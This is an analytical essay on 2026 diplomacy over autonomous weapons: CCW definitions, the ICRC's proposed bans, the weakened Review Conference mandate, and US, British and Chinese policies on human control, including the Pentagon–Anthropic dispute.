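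The text may not cover some attacks at all. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded before the adoption how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers intended it for, so it includes a gun with an automatic mode even if the gun was designed mainly for manual use. But the chair distinguished a category of targets, such as tanks in general, from a specific group that people have picked, such as one particular formation. Only the first clearly brings a weapon within the definition. Drones sent to destroy one chosen column of tanks would apparently fall outside it, even if they decided among themselves which tank to hit. Excluding them is sensible if the column stays together and no civilians join it. If civilians did join, IHL would still apply, but the new measures on human control would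 not.

### Türkiye's reading

A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye said on the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. In its interpretation, the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also interpreted "must" as binding each state only to obligations it already has. This matters to Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I. Türkiye added that a weapon may act autonomously within a mission that a human authorised earlier, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty.

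One state's statement does not decide what the text means for the other 127, but hardly anyone disputed that the text does not require constant direct control. Norway and Pakistan both accepted this, though they wanted stronger wording. Many delegations agreed with Türkiye that the group was not inventing a new standard. Australia called control and judgement a means of complying with IHL rather than a separate duty, and the Red Cross derived control over effects from existing rules. They disagreed about how much control those rules already require, and a text that only refers back to the rules cannot resolve that. Belgium therefore warned against merely restating IHL.

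### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to adopt new bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it has recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, together with effective human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might use them and that armed groups might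 acquire or misuse them.

A second addition would limit the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Unlike these, other objects are lawful targets only because of how someone uses them, and that use can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A machine that learned to attack the bus while it carried soldiers may wrongly attack it afterwards.

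These rules would sort the weapons described earlier fairly clearly:

| Weapon | Result under the two additions |
|---|---|
| Phalanx firing at a missile | Allowed |
| Harpy searching for military radars | Allowed, if its users can limit the effects |
| Russian drone sent to a petrol station | Forbidden if it counts as autonomous, since a petrol station is not military by nature |
| Ukrainian "Terminator" drones, if the account is true | Forbidden |
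| Gun that fires at anyone who crosses a border | Forbidden, even if a guard has a veto |

A major advantage of the proposal is that it does not depend on how well a supervisor performs. A commander can check whether a weapon is designed to target people far more easily than predict whether a tired officer will notice a mistake. The military disadvantage is that autonomous weapons could not attack the ordinary trucks that armies use to move soldiers and ammunition, even on a road with no civilian traffic. The rules also would not prevent misidentification. A gun restricted to targeting missiles may still shoot down an aircraft that its software mistakes for a missile, as Patriot did.

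The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because people can dispute what "sufficiently" means and nobody can explain every output of a neural network. A state could at least require tests that show how often a weapon errs and in what conditions. The ICRC supported the July draft partly because it called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Those words have since been removed, leaving only the general prohibition on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit.

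### Two more years of talks

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of its members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority could not start negotiations on its own. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had also called on the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

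The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. An Irish-led coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty at the conference.

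*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate shrank. Løvold favours a treaty. The final sessions were held in private, so parts of his account rely on what delegates told him.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, its main parts stood in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
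3. On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty.
5. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

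The conference adopted this last version by consensus, so there was no vote to record each state's position. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Either the United States or Russia could veto a protocol at that point.

Russia argued that existing international humanitarian law already covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, it called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose the form and methods of that control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold blames both governments in his headline, though the objections he reports from the last night were Russia's. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step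 forward" after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Thöni has a point, since the group's earlier mandate covered only "elements" and the new one covers an instrument. But the same states will resume their disagreement under the same consensus rule, and the new mandate does not commit them to any prohibition.

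### What governments require of themselves

Until there is a treaty, national policy decides how much supervision a weapon gets beyond what IHL requires. The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like "context-appropriate", "appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the place. It does not require a person to approve each target. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and these systems leave a supervisor the least time.

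The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September, a day before the experts' official adoption date, to update this directive. Whatever the new wording, this shows how quickly a government can reopen a rule it has imposed only on itself.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, showed that the phrase settles little. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon replied that it did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement either, but that a supplier should not restrict lawful uses. It then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic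 sued.

Both sides had a reasonable argument. An elected government is a better body than a company to decide how an army fights, and a contract protects civilians only as long as the army keeps that supplier. But the company knew its model's weaknesses, and no US law clearly forbade the use it was worried about. A statute or treaty that set the limit would have made the contract restriction unnecessary.

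China's policy forbids very little, although it sounds stricter. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, China called autonomous weapons "unacceptable" if they have five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of the task, nobody can terminate them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve by learning in ways people did not expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the definition excludes any weapon with a working off switch, even if its supervisor is much too slow to use it. It also excludes a drone that nobody can recall but that does not learn. In the September debate, China called human control a core element, but it opposed listing limits on duration and area and wanted deactivation features included "as needed".

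Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Its 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase broad enough to include decisions made before launch. In September 2026 British diplomats stressed human judgement about expected effects, which armed forces put into practice through controls on the weapon and on where they use it. Britain did not join the Irish-led call for negotiations. Its policy therefore resembles the American one in practice, although it puts more emphasis on human control as essential to obeying the law.

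US President Trump and Chinese President Xi also discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

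The two accounts do not conflict, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", and neither government explained whether activating a swarm would count as human involvement or control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is easier to interpret because it concerns a single, rare decision, while a promise about all military decisions would have to cover thousands a day.

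### Should supervision be a binding rule?

Supporters of a treaty can first point out that IHL requires attackers to do what is feasible but does not specify how many drones one person may supervise or how much time that person needs. A treaty could require each state to measure these limits in realistic tests and stay within them. States have set technical standards under the CCW before, in its 1996 rules on self-destructing mines.

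Their second argument is about competition. If one army removes its supervisors to gain a few seconds, its enemy has a reason to do the same, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge. A national policy cannot solve this problem because it restrains only the government that adopts it.

Opponents reply that an army could meet a duty to supervise by seating someone in front of a screen to approve a target every 20 seconds, and then claim that a human had decided. A strict minimum time for each decision would avoid this but would forbid missile defences that protect crews and towns. A rule that made an exception wherever supervision was not "feasible" would change little.

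Careful drafting can answer much of this. States could exempt defences against incoming missiles and rockets, require real-time supervision where civilians are likely to appear, and define supervision by tested performance instead of a person's presence. Compliance is a more serious difficulty, because a software change that no foreign inspector would see may remove a drone's need for approval before each attack from one day to the next. Wreckage sometimes shows whether a drone needed approval, as the missing antennas did in Zaporizhzhia. The kind of records that Alston wanted would also help, but only if the army that holds them shares them.

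The other difficulty is getting states to join. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, because any government can veto an agreement within it. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine ban because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure, since the states most exposed to unsupervised drones may be the least willing to give them up. The mine ban still led many countries to destroy their stockpiles. A treaty joined only by willing states could likewise set a standard for those states' armies and arms makers, but it would not protect people in Zaporizhzhia unless Russia accepted it.
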